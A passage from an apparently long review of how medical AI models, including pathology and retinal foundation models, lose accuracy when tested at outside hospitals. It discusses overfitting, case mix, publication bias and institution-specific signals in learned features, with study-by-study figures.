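|---|---|---|---|
| MRI, Indian hospital | Accuracy | 96.4% | 98.2% |
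| EEG, University of Iowa | Accuracy | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Several data types combined, two outside cohorts | Accuracy | 97.5% | 96.2% and 95.8% |
| EEG, three American cohorts | Accuracy | 92.5% | 90.2% |
| EEG, University of Iowa | Accuracy | 99.4% | 95.3% |
| MRI, 40 scans from another dataset | Accuracy | 96% | 67% |
| Blood or spinal fluid markers | AUROC | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Voice, clinical and other English speech | AUROC | 0.89 | 0.77 to 0.82 |
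| Voice, Italian and British recordings | AUROC | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Handwriting, a language left out each time | Balanced accuracy | about 82% | 38% to 65% |

Eight of the ten scores fell. The median change in accuracy was a drop of about two points, and all three AUROCs fell by roughly 0.1 to 0.2. The handwriting and voice models did particularly badly, perhaps because language and recording conditions affect both kinds of data.

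The largest fall in accuracy, 29 points, comes from a test on 20 patients and 20 controls. The model classified 27 of the 40 correctly, which is 67.5%, with a 95% interval of about 52% to 80%. The true loss could be anywhere from about 16 to 44 points, but it is very unlikely to be zero.

Pinto Neto and Pinho warn against using the ten studies that reported both internal and external performance to estimate the usual drop. The ten are self-selected, and they have little in common because they cover six kinds of data. Nobody knows how the models in the other 244 studies would perform at another hospital.

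### Why averages over different models can mislead

Some reviews appear to find little or no loss on outside data. In the lupus review, the nine externally tested studies had a pooled sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.92. The 20 studies with only internal validation had 0.92 and 0.94. In *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning* (2026), which covers photographs of age-related macular degeneration, the externally tested studies did slightly better than the others. In the ulcerative colitis review, the pooled AUROC was 0.87 on outside data and 0.83 on internal data.

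These comparisons are between different models. The nine lupus models with outside tests may have been better than the other 20, or may have solved easier tasks. In the colitis review, only six of the 30 studies had both kinds of validation, so the 0.87 and the 0.83 come mostly from different models. Measuring the drop in performance requires testing the same model on both datasets, as Yu and colleagues did.

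A pooled average also doesn't show how much the models differ. For the nine lupus studies, the 95% prediction interval for sensitivity, the range where a new study's result would probably fall, was 0.32 to 0.99. A hospital that installs such a model could find nearly every case or miss two-thirds of them. None of the 29 studies reported calibration.

### Models built on hospital records

Prediction models that use blood tests, age and other routine measurements have a longer history of outside testing than imaging models. *External Validations of Cardiovascular Clinical Prediction Models* (Wessler, Nelson and colleagues, 2021) tracked 1,382 models for heart and vascular disease and found no published outside test for 58% of them. The rest had 2,030 outside tests, and the AUROC was lower than in the development data in 81% of the tests that reported one. The median loss was 11% of the model's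 margin above chance, which would turn an AUROC of 0.80 into 0.77.

Losses can be larger in intensive care. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* (2025) reports that AUROCs often dropped by 0.05 to 0.1 on outside data. In a later review of warning systems for the same condition, *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* (2026), one model's score fell from 0.911 to between 0.760 and 0.865 at four other sites. Another model scored 0.720 internally, 0.577 in one outside cohort and 0.798 in a second. Only two of the 13 studies in the review reported calibration, and the model in one of them overestimated the risk.

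The best-known case is a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that Epic, a large supplier of hospital record software, built into its product. Hundreds of American hospitals had the system before anyone independent published a large test of it. Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) ran it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and measured 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*). At the alert threshold tested, the model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised alerts in 18% of stays.

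Too little training data can't explain this, because Epic had trained the model on about 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems. A later Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), points to a different cause. The model's AUROC was 0.62 on all predictions made before a patient met the formal criteria for sepsis, but 0.47 when limited to those also made before doctors had begun to act, for example by ordering blood cultures or antibiotics. Much of what the model detected was probably the doctors' own suspicion. Signs of that suspicion are in the hospital record wherever the model runs, so it could have scored respectably at a second hospital without giving anyone an earlier warning.

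### The schizophrenia trials

*Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) is the most careful test outside imaging and hospital records. It examined predictions of which patients with schizophrenia would be in remission four weeks after starting treatment in a drug trial. The data came from five international trials, which included 1,513 patients with the necessary data. The trials were unusually alike in that they all compared an antipsychotic drug with a placebo, used the same symptom scale and measured the outcome at four weeks.

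The researchers registered the study design in 2016. For each trial, they fitted an elastic net, a penalised regression that shrinks the influence of weak inputs, to 217 variables. The table shows the average balanced accuracy.

| Test | Balanced accuracy | Better than chance |
|---|---|---|
| The patients the model trained on | 72% | 5 of 5 models |
| Cross-validation within the trial | 60% | 3 of 5 models |
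| A different trial | 54% | 3 of 20 pairs |
| Train on four trials, test on the fifth | 54% | 2 of 5 trials |

The paper's summary contrasts high accuracy within a trial with chance-level accuracy outside it. But 12 of the 18 points of lost accuracy disappeared in cross-validation, before the model was tested on patients from another trial. That part of the drop is ordinary overfitting. Testing on new trials lowered accuracy by another six points, from ten points above chance to four.

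Chekroud and colleagues discuss three explanations for the second loss. The patients may differ too much between trials, the trials may not have collected the right data, or outcomes may depend on details that are the same for everyone in a trial, so a model trained on that trial can't learn their effect. They found little evidence that predictions transferred even between the most similar trials.

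Hieronymus and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, proposed a simpler explanation, that 217 variables were too many for the number of patients. They pooled 18 placebo-controlled trials and randomly drew training and test patients from the pool, in the same numbers as Chekroud and colleagues had used. Since every trial could supply patients to both the training and test sets, differences between trials couldn't cause a failure to predict outcomes in the test patients.

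With 33 variables (30 symptom ratings, age, sex and whether the patient received the drug), a random forest had a balanced accuracy of 61%. Adding 104 columns of random numbers lowered this to 53%. Adding 184 random columns lowered the elastic net's balanced accuracy from 58% to 54%. So useless inputs alone could reduce a model's accuracy to roughly the level that Chekroud and colleagues had measured between trials.

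Hieronymus and colleagues also tested a combination of five models on three further trials not used in training. The combination scored 63% after training on 384 patients and 68% after training on 4,384. When they left out each of the 18 trials in turn, the scores for 16 were within the range they would expect from random sampling.

The reply's results make overfitting the more likely cause of the original failure, though they don't rule out differences between trials. The researchers chose the 33 variables partly because these had looked promising in earlier analyses, which may have given them an advantage. All the trials tested one of two closely related drugs. A balanced accuracy of 68% is still too low to use for choosing a patient's treatment.

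Other work in psychiatry is consistent with the idea that models with fewer inputs hold up better on outside data. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* (2025) used 594 people with established schizophrenia and 323 with a first episode of psychosis. Models of remission scored 62% to 69% in cross-validation and 64% to 66% when each was tested on the other group, and eight or nine variables were enough. Predicting who will develop psychosis has gone less well. In *Predicting conversion to psychosis using machine learning* (2025), a model was better than chance on an independent dataset, but most versions were poor at identifying the people who later became ill. An earlier model for the same task had dropped from 85% accuracy to 73%.

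### Contests with hidden test data

In a blind contest, the organisers keep the test data to themselves and run the submitted programs on it, so teams can't tune their models on the test patients or withhold a bad result. But the hidden data may come from the same hospitals as the training data. In the autism imaging contest, the best entries' AUROC was about 0.08 lower at a site added later than on the organisers' private test set.

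*SzCORE as a benchmark* (Dan, Shahbazinia and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest of this kind for seizure detection. The test data were 4,360 hours of continuous EEG from 65 people, in which specialists had marked the seizures. Nineteen teams took part, and the organisers evaluated 28 programs. The winner detected 37% of the seizures, and 45% of its alarms were correct.

Published seizure detectors often score above 90%, but a good part of the gap between these scores and the contest results comes from the difference in tasks. Many papers classify short, preselected windows, often with far more seizure windows than a real recording contains. The contest required programs to find each seizure in days of ordinary EEG, with frequent artifacts from movement and chewing. The same model could score very well on the first task and poorly on the second. The contest result is closer to how a detector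 would perform on a hospital ward.

### A lower score without overfitting

A model's score can also fall on outside data because of case mix, when the new patients are more alike and so harder to rank. The drop can be large even for a perfect model.

Suppose a model sorts patients into two groups and predicts each group's risk exactly. At hospital A, half the patients have a 10% risk of a disease and the other half have a 90% risk. At hospital B, the two halves have risks of 40% and 60%. At both hospitals, 50% of patients have the disease.

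- At A, 90% of the ill patients and 10% of the healthy ones are in the high-risk group. A random ill patient has a higher score than a random healthy one with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and they tie with probability 0.18. The AUROC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90.
- At B, the same calculation gives 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.48/2 = 0.60.

The AUROC falls by 0.30, even though the model's risk estimates were correct for everyone and it never overfitted. A resembles a study that compares clearly ill patients with healthy volunteers, while B resembles a hospital that sees only referrals with uncertain diagnoses.

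Researchers can check how much of a fall has this cause. They take the risks that the model predicts for the outside patients and calculate the AUROC they would expect if every risk were correct:

Σ pᵢ(1 − pⱼ)sᵢⱼ / Σ pᵢ(1 − pⱼ)

The sums run over all pairs of different patients. Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the patients' predicted risks, and sᵢⱼ is 1 if pᵢ is higher, ½ if the two are equal and 0 otherwise. The formula gives 0.60 at hospital B. If the observed AUROC is also 0.60, the case mix explains the whole fall. If it is 0.52, the model has also lost some of its ability to rank patients. The method assumes that the predicted risks are well calibrated at the new hospital, so researchers may have to recalibrate the model first.

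Wessler and colleagues found indirect evidence that the choice of patients matters. They graded each outside test by how closely its patients matched those in the original study. The median loss was 3.7% of the margin above chance for closely matched patients and 17.2% for distantly related ones. We can't tell from this whether the larger loss came from harder patients or from models relying on local quirks, because both explanations become more likely as the setting changes. Still, a loss of 0.03 is less reassuring at a similar hospital than in a very different population.

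### How publication affects the size of the loss

Selective publication distorts these figures in two opposite directions.

Selective publication can exaggerate how much accuracy models lose on outside data, because it favors high internal scores. Suppose many teams build models that are right for 75% of patients everywhere, and each team tests its model on 100 of its own patients. Some teams score higher by luck. If only the teams that score at least 80% publish, their average internal accuracy is about 82%. When other researchers test those models on large outside groups, the average is 75%. The published results show a loss of about seven points, even though the models work equally well in both places.

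The drop still matters, because a doctor who read the papers would expect 82% and get 75%. The remedy is to use larger internal test sets and publish all results. More varied training data would not help.

Selection also works in the other direction when teams don't publish poor outside results. Kelly and colleagues suspect this, because so many of the externally tested radiology models did well on both internal and external data. The brain tumour review suggests that groups with stronger models may also be more willing to seek an outside test. If so, models without an outside test would lose more performance on outside data than those with one.

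A paper can also mention an outside test but leave out a bad result. In the Parkinson's review, seven of the 20 studies with outside tests didn't report those results separately, though six of the seven reported internal accuracies between 90% and 100%. Some of these omissions may be harmless. Two of the seven studies trained on some datasets and tested on the rest in rotation, and may have reported only one overall figure. But a reader can't tell which of the seven, if any, did poorly on outside data.

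Nobody knows which of the two effects is larger. Contests and independent re-tests, such as the Michigan study of Epic's model, avoid most of the second effect because someone other than the developer decides whether to publish.

### Models that hold up

Some results hold up on outside data. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma* (Bravo-Gonzalez, Dominguez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 studies of models that distinguish this eye cancer from harmless lesions such as moles. Three studies tested their models on outside patients. The AUROC rose from 0.864 on internal data to 0.931 on outside data in the first, fell from 0.885 to 0.880 in the second and rose from 0.849 to 0.861 in the third.

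Two of the three relied on short lists of clinically meaningful features. One was a penalised regression on features such as tumour height and fluid under the retina, which doctors already use to judge these lesions. Its developers had corrected the internal AUROC for overfitting, from 0.880 to 0.849, and the AUROC on outside data agrees with the corrected figure. Compared with the uncorrected figure, it would have looked like a small drop in performance.

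Other measures of performance can change on outside data even when AUROC holds steady. The regression's predicted risks were poorly calibrated in the outside group. In the second study, sensitivity fell from 100% on the internal test images to 80% on 53 outside images, while specificity rose from 74% to 81%. The images came from small groups, so these changes could be due to chance, but going from missing no melanomas to missing one in five would matter in practice.

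The review suggests that the AUROC may have increased in the study where it rose because the outside patients' moles turned into melanoma at a different rate, possibly a higher one. A change in that rate alone would not alter the AUROC, so the patients would have to differ in some other way too, for example by having more clear-cut cases.

Commercial products for breast screening have also done reasonably well. *Independent External Validation of Artificial Intelligence Algorithms for Automated Interpretation* covers 13 studies with 148,361 patients, most of them tests of products already on sale. In three of five studies, the program alone had a higher AUROC than radiologists, by 0.02 to 0.13. In all five studies that combined the program's reading with a radiologist's, the two together did better than the radiologist alone. All of these tests used existing records, and most had weaknesses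 in how they chose patients or confirmed cancers. Still, they show that mammogram models don't always lose as much accuracy on outside data as the six models did.

### When an outside score is too good

A near-perfect score on outside data can be a warning sign. *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*, in Radiology Business, quotes Yu and colleagues on two possible causes. The outside dataset may contain only obvious cases. The algorithm with the largest gain in their review had been tested on a public collection of breast ultrasound images with very straightforward examples. The images may also contain a clue unrelated to the disease, such as a radiographer's marker or text burned into the picture.

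A clue like this can be present at both hospitals, for example if both send urgent cases to a particular scanner. External validation only exposes shortcuts that differ between the two hospitals.

The EEG model for Parkinson's disease that scored 99.7% internally and 99.9% at the University of Iowa deserves this kind of scrutiny. Pinto Neto and Pinho cite evidence that specialists diagnose the disease correctly in only about 80% to 84% of cases. If some diagnoses in a dataset are wrong, a model that detects the disease itself should disagree with them. Agreement of 99.9% would then mean that the model had found something else that tracks the label, such as how the clinic recorded its patients. This argument is weaker for research cohorts, which mostly recruit people who have had symptoms for years and whose diagnoses are more certain. The result may be genuine, but the high external score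 is not enough to establish that.

Researchers can check an outside result in several ways. As in an internal test, they can look for patients who appear in both datasets and see how well age and sex alone predict the diagnosis. They can also train a model on only the parts of the image or signal that should contain no information about the disease, such as the corners of an X-ray, and see whether it still scores well. The most informative check is a second outside test in which one clinic recorded both patients and controls on the same equipment, and the controls were people doctors had suspected of having the disease.

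## Do foundation models hold up better on outside data than earlier models?

There is good reason to expect foundation models to hold up better on outside data than earlier models. Pretraining on images from many hospitals exposes a model to many scanners, stains and kinds of patient before fine-tuning. The model then only has to learn from the labelled patients which of its features matter for the diagnosis, so fine-tuning on a small dataset from one hospital should tie it less closely to that hospital's equipment.

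A network that learns by filling in hidden parts of an image does better if it can identify which scanner and stain produced the visible parts. EEG models probably benefit in a similar way from identifying whose recording it is. Pretraining on many hospitals could therefore have the drawback of teaching a model to tell hospitals apart.

"Holding up" can mean scoring well on outside patients or scoring nearly as well on them as on internal data. A model that scores 0.60 on both shows no drop, but a hospital would still prefer one that falls from 0.85 on internal data to 0.78 on outside patients.

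Few studies test foundation models and conventional networks on the same outside patients. In those that do, the foundation models did better on some tasks, about as well on others and worse on one.

### Breast cancer survival in Sweden

In *Benchmarking Pathology Foundation Models for Breast Cancer Survival Prediction*, Gustafsson, Boissin and colleagues (2026) compared 12 frozen pathology encoders with a frozen ResNet-50, an older network pretrained on 1.3 million everyday photographs. They trained survival models on tumour slides from 2,315 patients at one Stockholm hospital, then tested the finished models on 3,119 patients from another Stockholm hospital and from Lund. None of the pathology encoders was pretrained on any of the three cohorts.

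The rest of the pipeline was the same for every encoder. A statistical model summarised each slide's tiles as 16 recurring tissue patterns, and a small network turned the summary into a risk score. The researchers evaluated the risk scores with the C-index, the share of comparable patient pairs in which the patient with the higher predicted risk has the earlier event. A C-index of 0.5 is chance level, as with AUROC.

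For predicting recurrence or death, the best encoder, H-optimus-1, scored 0.678 (interval 0.656 to 0.700), compared with 0.612 (0.588 to 0.635) for ResNet-50. The ten most recent pathology encoders all scored between 0.656 and 0.678, with overlapping intervals, so pretraining on tissue mattered much more than which of these encoders was used.

The researchers also retrained the models on random subsets of the patients, and H-optimus-1 did better than ResNet-50 at every size. With 10% of the patients, about 230 people, H-optimus-1 scored 0.578 and ResNet-50 scored 0.533. Both scores are poor, probably because 230 patients supply only about 35 recurrences or deaths to learn from. H-optimus-1 needed 25% of the patients to match ResNet-50 trained on all of them.

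This is the clearest advantage for foundation models, but the test has limits. All three cohorts come from one country, and two come from the same city. The benchmark compares only scores on outside data, so it can't show whether the pathology encoders' performance dropped less than ResNet-50's. A team using ResNet-50 would also normally fine-tune it.

### Dividing cells, with the older networks fully fine-tuned

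Banerjee, Weiss and colleagues (2025) fully fine-tuned the older networks in *Benchmarking Deep Learning and Vision Foundation Models for Atypical vs. Normal Mitosis*. The task is to decide whether a tumour cell is dividing normally, since abnormal divisions are a sign of a more aggressive cancer. They trained every model on part of a set of 3,720 cells from human breast cancers and tested it on the rest, then on two outside sets: 746 cells from 179 other breast cancer patients, and 2,107 cells from six other kinds of human and dog tumour.

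The table gives balanced accuracy, averaged over the models in each row.

| Method | Same source | Other breast cancers | Six other tumour types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three networks pretrained on photographs, full fine-tuning | 78.1% | 76.1% | 74.0% |
| Seven pathology encoders, LoRA | 77.6% | 74.0% | 71.5% |
| The same seven encoders, linear probe | 61.5% | 62.3% | 57.1% |

The pathology encoders with LoRA performed about as well as the older networks on internal data but lost slightly more performance on both outside sets, although the differences between the two groups were not statistically significant. The best single model on each outside set was a network pretrained on photographs.

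The linear probes look the most stable on the other breast cancers, where their average rose by a point. But their accuracy was low to begin with, so it had little room to fall. On the six other tumour types, their margin above chance fell 38%, from 11.5 points to 7.1, while that of the fully fine-tuned networks fell 15%.

The probes may also have been undertrained, because they were trained with the same very small learning rate as the large networks. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the scores were low because many of the encoders were not pretrained on tissue at this high magnification. They did not fully fine-tune any pathology encoder, so the study can't separate the effect of the pretraining data from that of the adaptation method.

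### A large fall with a frozen encoder

Frozen encoders can lose a lot of accuracy on outside patients. In *Conserved Immune Topology Improves Pathology Foundation Model Generalization for Cross-Cancer MSI-H Prediction*, Raju (2026) trained small networks on features from the frozen encoder UNI2-h, using slides from 301 colon cancer patients. The networks predicted whether a tumour has a DNA repair defect that doctors consider when deciding on immunotherapy.

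The AUROC was about 0.94 in cross-validation. On 105 colon cancer patients from a different institution with different scanners, it was between 0.79 and 0.81, depending on which small network was used. Only 24 of the 105 had the defect, so the interval around 0.80 is wide, roughly 0.69 to 0.91, but its upper end is still below the cross-validation score. On 308 patients with stomach cancer, one of the networks scored 0.66.

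Raju compared foundation models only with each other, so a conventional network might have fallen further or less far.

### How much of the hospital is in the features?

A fall like this is easier to understand if the encoder's features describe the hospital as well as the tissue. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, designed a measure of this called the robustness index. They used 2,000 tissue tiles from five kinds of cancer and five medical centres, and calculated the index for each encoder as follows:

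1. Turn every tile into features.
2. For each tile, find the 50 other tiles with the most similar features.
3. Count how many of the 50 show the same cancer type, and how many come from the same centre.
4. Add up each count over all 2,000 tiles, and divide the cancer total by the centre total.

If a typical tile has 30 neighbours with the same cancer and 40 from the same centre, the index is 30/40 = 0.75. An index above 1 means that tiles with similar features share a cancer more often than they share a centre.

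Of the ten encoders, only Virchow2 had an index above 1, at 1.2. Virchow and UNI2-h each scored 0.93, UNI 0.88 and Phikon-v2 0.74. A simple classifier trained on UNI's features predicted the centre correctly for 95.6% of tiles and the cancer type for 71.3%. With Phikon-v2's features, it was correct for 99.3% and 83.0%.

When a tile is assigned the wrong cancer type because it resembles tiles of another cancer, about 20% of those similar tiles would be expected to come from its own centre. With Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest misleading tiles did.

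Ten tiles came from each slide, and tiles from one slide share both a cancer type and a centre, so they add equally to both totals and push the index towards 1. The index also depends on how many cancer types and centres the dataset has, so its values can't be compared across datasets.

Differences in stain colour explain only part of the institutional signature. In *Unveiling Institution-Specific Bias in Pathology Foundation Models*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on UNI's features to identify which of 13 institutions had supplied a breast tissue tile. It was correct for 67.5% of tiles, and for 50.0% after the researchers adjusted all the images to a common stain.

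An encoder whose features reveal which hospital a slide came from can still perform better than one whose features don't. When Gustafsson and colleagues mapped the slides of their two outside cohorts in two dimensions, the cohorts formed separate clusters for UNI and H-optimus-1 but not for ResNet-50, which predicted survival worst. The newer encoders seem to capture more information from each image, including where it came from.

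### What the signature costs

Lin and colleagues measured the drop in accuracy by using the same slides in each comparison and changing only how they divided the slides. They used the frozen encoders UNI, Prov-GigaPath and Virchow to identify cancer subtypes. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three encoders.

| Cancer | Same institutions in training and test | Different institutions | Subtype tied to institution, then reversed |
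|---|---|---|---|
| Lung (two subtypes) | 94% | 92% | 79% |
| Kidney (three subtypes) | 95% | 87% | 70% |
| Soft tissue (two subtypes) | 96% | 86% | 31% |

Scores fell by two to nine points when the models were tested at new institutions. The last column shows a stress test. In training, each institution supplied slides of only one subtype, and the researchers swapped the subtypes for the test, so a model that had learned to recognise the institution would give the wrong answer. On the soft tissue cancers, the models did worse than chance. This test used a slightly different set of slides, on which the models scored 93% to 95% with ordinary splits.

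A complete reversal is unlikely in a clinic, but the training setup is realistic because researchers often take their cases from a specialist centre and their controls from somewhere else. The encoders stayed frozen throughout, so training the small network on top was enough to pick up the shortcut.

### Removing the signature

Researchers can try to change the encoder itself. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, by a team mostly from the company Waiv, fine-tuned ten encoders to reduce the influence of scanners and stains. The table gives a robustness score on lymph-node tiles from five Dutch hospitals not used in the fine-tuning, and the average score on 63 whole-slide tasks.

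| Encoder | Robustness before | Robustness after | Slide tasks before | Slide tasks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 54.1 | 55.8 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.38 | 0.87 | 54.5 | 56.7 |
| UNI2-h | 0.54 | 0.90 | 55.6 | 57.3 |
| Virchow2 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 55.4 | 56.8 |
| Average of all ten | 0.52 | 0.81 | 54.9 | 56.6 |

Robustness rose for all ten encoders, as did the average score on the slide tasks. The robustness scores come from PathoROB, a newer benchmark that uses a different scale from de Jong and colleagues' index.

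The gain in accuracy is much smaller than the gain in robustness. The paper's abstract reports a 43% improvement in performance, but that figure is based on the models' relative rankings. The average score on the slide tasks rose by 1.7 points. Those scores come from the benchmark's standard splits, not from training at one hospital and testing at another, so they don't measure how much the change reduces the drop in performance at a new hospital. The obvious next test is to repeat an experiment like Lin and colleagues' with each encoder before and after the change.

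Another approach keeps the encoder unchanged and adds features that should mean the same thing at every hospital. Raju added ten numbers per tile that describe how immune cells seem to cluster in the tissue, because tumours with the DNA repair defect tend to attract these cells in several organs. On the outside colon cancer patients, the AUROC rose from 0.799 to 0.834 with one small network and from 0.787 to 0.828 with another, but did not change with a third. On stomach cancer it rose from 0.663 to 0.716. The colon results could easily be chance, because so few of the outside patients have the defect.

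### Retinal images

The most direct comparison comes from retinal photographs, where two studies fine-tuned RETFound and conventional networks on the same images and tested them all on the same outside cohorts.

In *Are Traditional Deep Learning Model Approaches as Effective as a Retinal-Specific Foundation*, Yew, Lei and colleagues (2025) compared RETFound with three networks pretrained on labelled everyday photographs: ResNet50, ViT-base and SwinV2. RETFound's lead developer co-wrote the paper. The tasks covered four eye conditions and three systemic diseases that leave traces in the retina. Most of the training images came from Singapore, and the outside cohorts came from Singapore, China, India, Spain, France and Britain.

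When trained on the full datasets, RETFound and the older networks performed about equally well on eye conditions, on both internal and outside data. With small training sets (at most 500 images for diabetic eye disease and 400 for glaucoma), RETFound detected both diseases better than ResNet50, but only about as well as SwinV2.

RETFound's advantage was clearer for systemic diseases when training images were few. After training on 400 images or fewer, its AUROC for high blood pressure was 0.730 to 0.740 in another Singapore cohort, compared with 0.653 to 0.720 for the older networks. In the UK Biobank, its AUROC was 0.599 to 0.622, compared with 0.557 to 0.612 for the older networks.

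Pretraining on retinal images gave RETFound a small lead on outside data, but it did not prevent a large drop in performance between Singapore and Britain. Yew and colleagues attribute the drop to ethnic differences between the populations. Age may also have contributed. The Singapore cohort was aged 25 to 95 and the British one 40 to 76. Blood pressure rises with age, and retinal photographs give strong clues to age, so people are easier to rank in the cohort with the wider age range.

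Sourav, Miti and Mony (2026) report a less favourable result in *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation*. They fine-tuned RETFound and several conventional networks on 3,059 photographs from two eye hospitals in Bangladesh to distinguish nine diagnoses. They then tested the frozen models on three public collections, measuring accuracy only on the diagnoses each collection shares with the training data. The table compares RETFound with ConvNeXt-Small, their best single conventional network.

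| Test | ConvNeXt-Small | RETFound |
|---|---|---|
| Internal accuracy (656 images) | 91.0% | 89.3% |
| Accuracy on RFMiD (1,300 images) | 68.4% | 58.7% |
| Accuracy on JSIEC (260 images) | 76.9% | 72.3% |
| AUROC for glaucoma on REFUGE (800 images) | 0.747 | 0.816 |
| Specificity for glaucoma on REFUGE | 23.1% | 8.1% |

The gap grew from under two points on internal data to almost ten on RFMiD. On REFUGE, RETFound ranked the eyes better than ConvNeXt-Small, but its cutoff was worse, and it labelled 92% of the healthy eyes as glaucoma. Recalibrating RETFound for the new camera might recover much of the loss on REFUGE, though not the loss on RFMiD.

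The researchers ran RETFound once, with its default settings, and say that more careful tuning might narrow the difference. The Bangladeshi collection has no patient identifiers, so they split it by image, which may have inflated every model's internal scores. Some of the outside images may also have been in RETFound's pretraining data, which would inflate its results on them.

Sourav and colleagues also added a small network that examines only the optic disc, the part of the eye that glaucoma damages. Averaging its output with RETFound's for the three diagnoses the small network covers raised RETFound's accuracy on RFMiD from 58.7% to 73.9%. Adding the same network to a combination of three conventional networks raised accuracy from 68.4% to 80.9%, but that was the most favourable of three training runs, and in one of the others accuracy fell by 1.9 points. RETFound's result comes from a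 single run, so we can't tell whether its gain is equally unstable.

RETFound has done better at outlining structures in the eye. *FunduSegmenter* (2025) adapted it to mark the optic disc and the cup within it, and outperformed six other systems overall, including on outside data. The training images came from five sources, which may have made the model less dependent on any one of them.

Reviews of the field don't settle whether foundation models hold up better on outside data than earlier models. *A systematic review of vision and vision-language foundation models in ophthalmology* (Jin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) covers ten studies and lists all of them as externally validated, although the entry for one reads "Yes (Internal)". It reports an AUROC of 0.94 for RETFound on internal data and 0.86 on outside data, but these figures can't be compared directly because the first is for diabetic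 eye disease and the second is for a form of macular degeneration.

### Head CT

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *3D Foundation Model for Generalizable Disease Detection in Head Computed Tomography*, pretrained a model on 361,663 head CT scans. All the scans came from one New York health system, so the model had limited exposure to data from other hospitals. The team then fine-tuned it to detect ten conditions, including several kinds of bleeding, tumours and dementia.

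The pretrained model's average AUROC on internal scans was 0.852, compared with 0.734 for the same network trained from random weights. It scored higher on outside data, with 0.904 for a Long Island hospital and 0.923 for a public collection, but the researchers fine-tuned it again on scans from the same source before each test. Those scores, and the 0.748 and 0.824 for the network trained from random weights, therefore come from internal validation at a new site.

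Zhu and colleagues also tested the finished model, unchanged, on three outside datasets and report AUROCs similar to the internal ones. This is encouraging, but one of the datasets came from a Long Island hospital that now belongs to the health system that supplied the internal data. Also, the internal labels came from diagnosis codes and medication records, while radiologists labelled the public datasets, so cleaner labels there could have hidden a real drop in performance.

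The unchanged model did better than local fine-tuning on the smallest outside collection, which had 1,120 training scans from India, but local fine-tuning helped on the two larger collections. A hospital with few labelled scans may therefore do best with a model that someone else has fine-tuned on a large dataset.

### Does full fine-tuning lose more than a frozen encoder?

Feature distortion predicts that it should, and in Kumar and colleagues' experiments on photographs it did.

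The medical results don't show the same pattern. On dividing cells, the fully fine-tuned networks beat the frozen encoders by 14 to 17 points on outside data, but the two groups were pretrained differently. On head CT, Zhu and colleagues found that training only a classifier worked nearly as well as full fine-tuning, but that comparison also used models trained on each dataset's own scans. Sourav and colleagues fully fine-tuned RETFound and saw a large drop in performance, but they had no frozen version for comparison.

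A direct answer would require adapting one encoder to the same patients at one hospital, once with its weights frozen and once with them fine-tuned, and testing both versions unchanged at another hospital. None of these studies reports scores for that experiment. Freezing the encoder is not enough on its own, since Raju and Lin and colleagues measured drops in performance with frozen encoders.

All of these comparisons use images, so the results may not carry over to language models fine-tuned on one hospital's notes. Notes also have local features, such as templates, abbreviations and billing phrases, and a model could rely on them as pathology models rely on stains.
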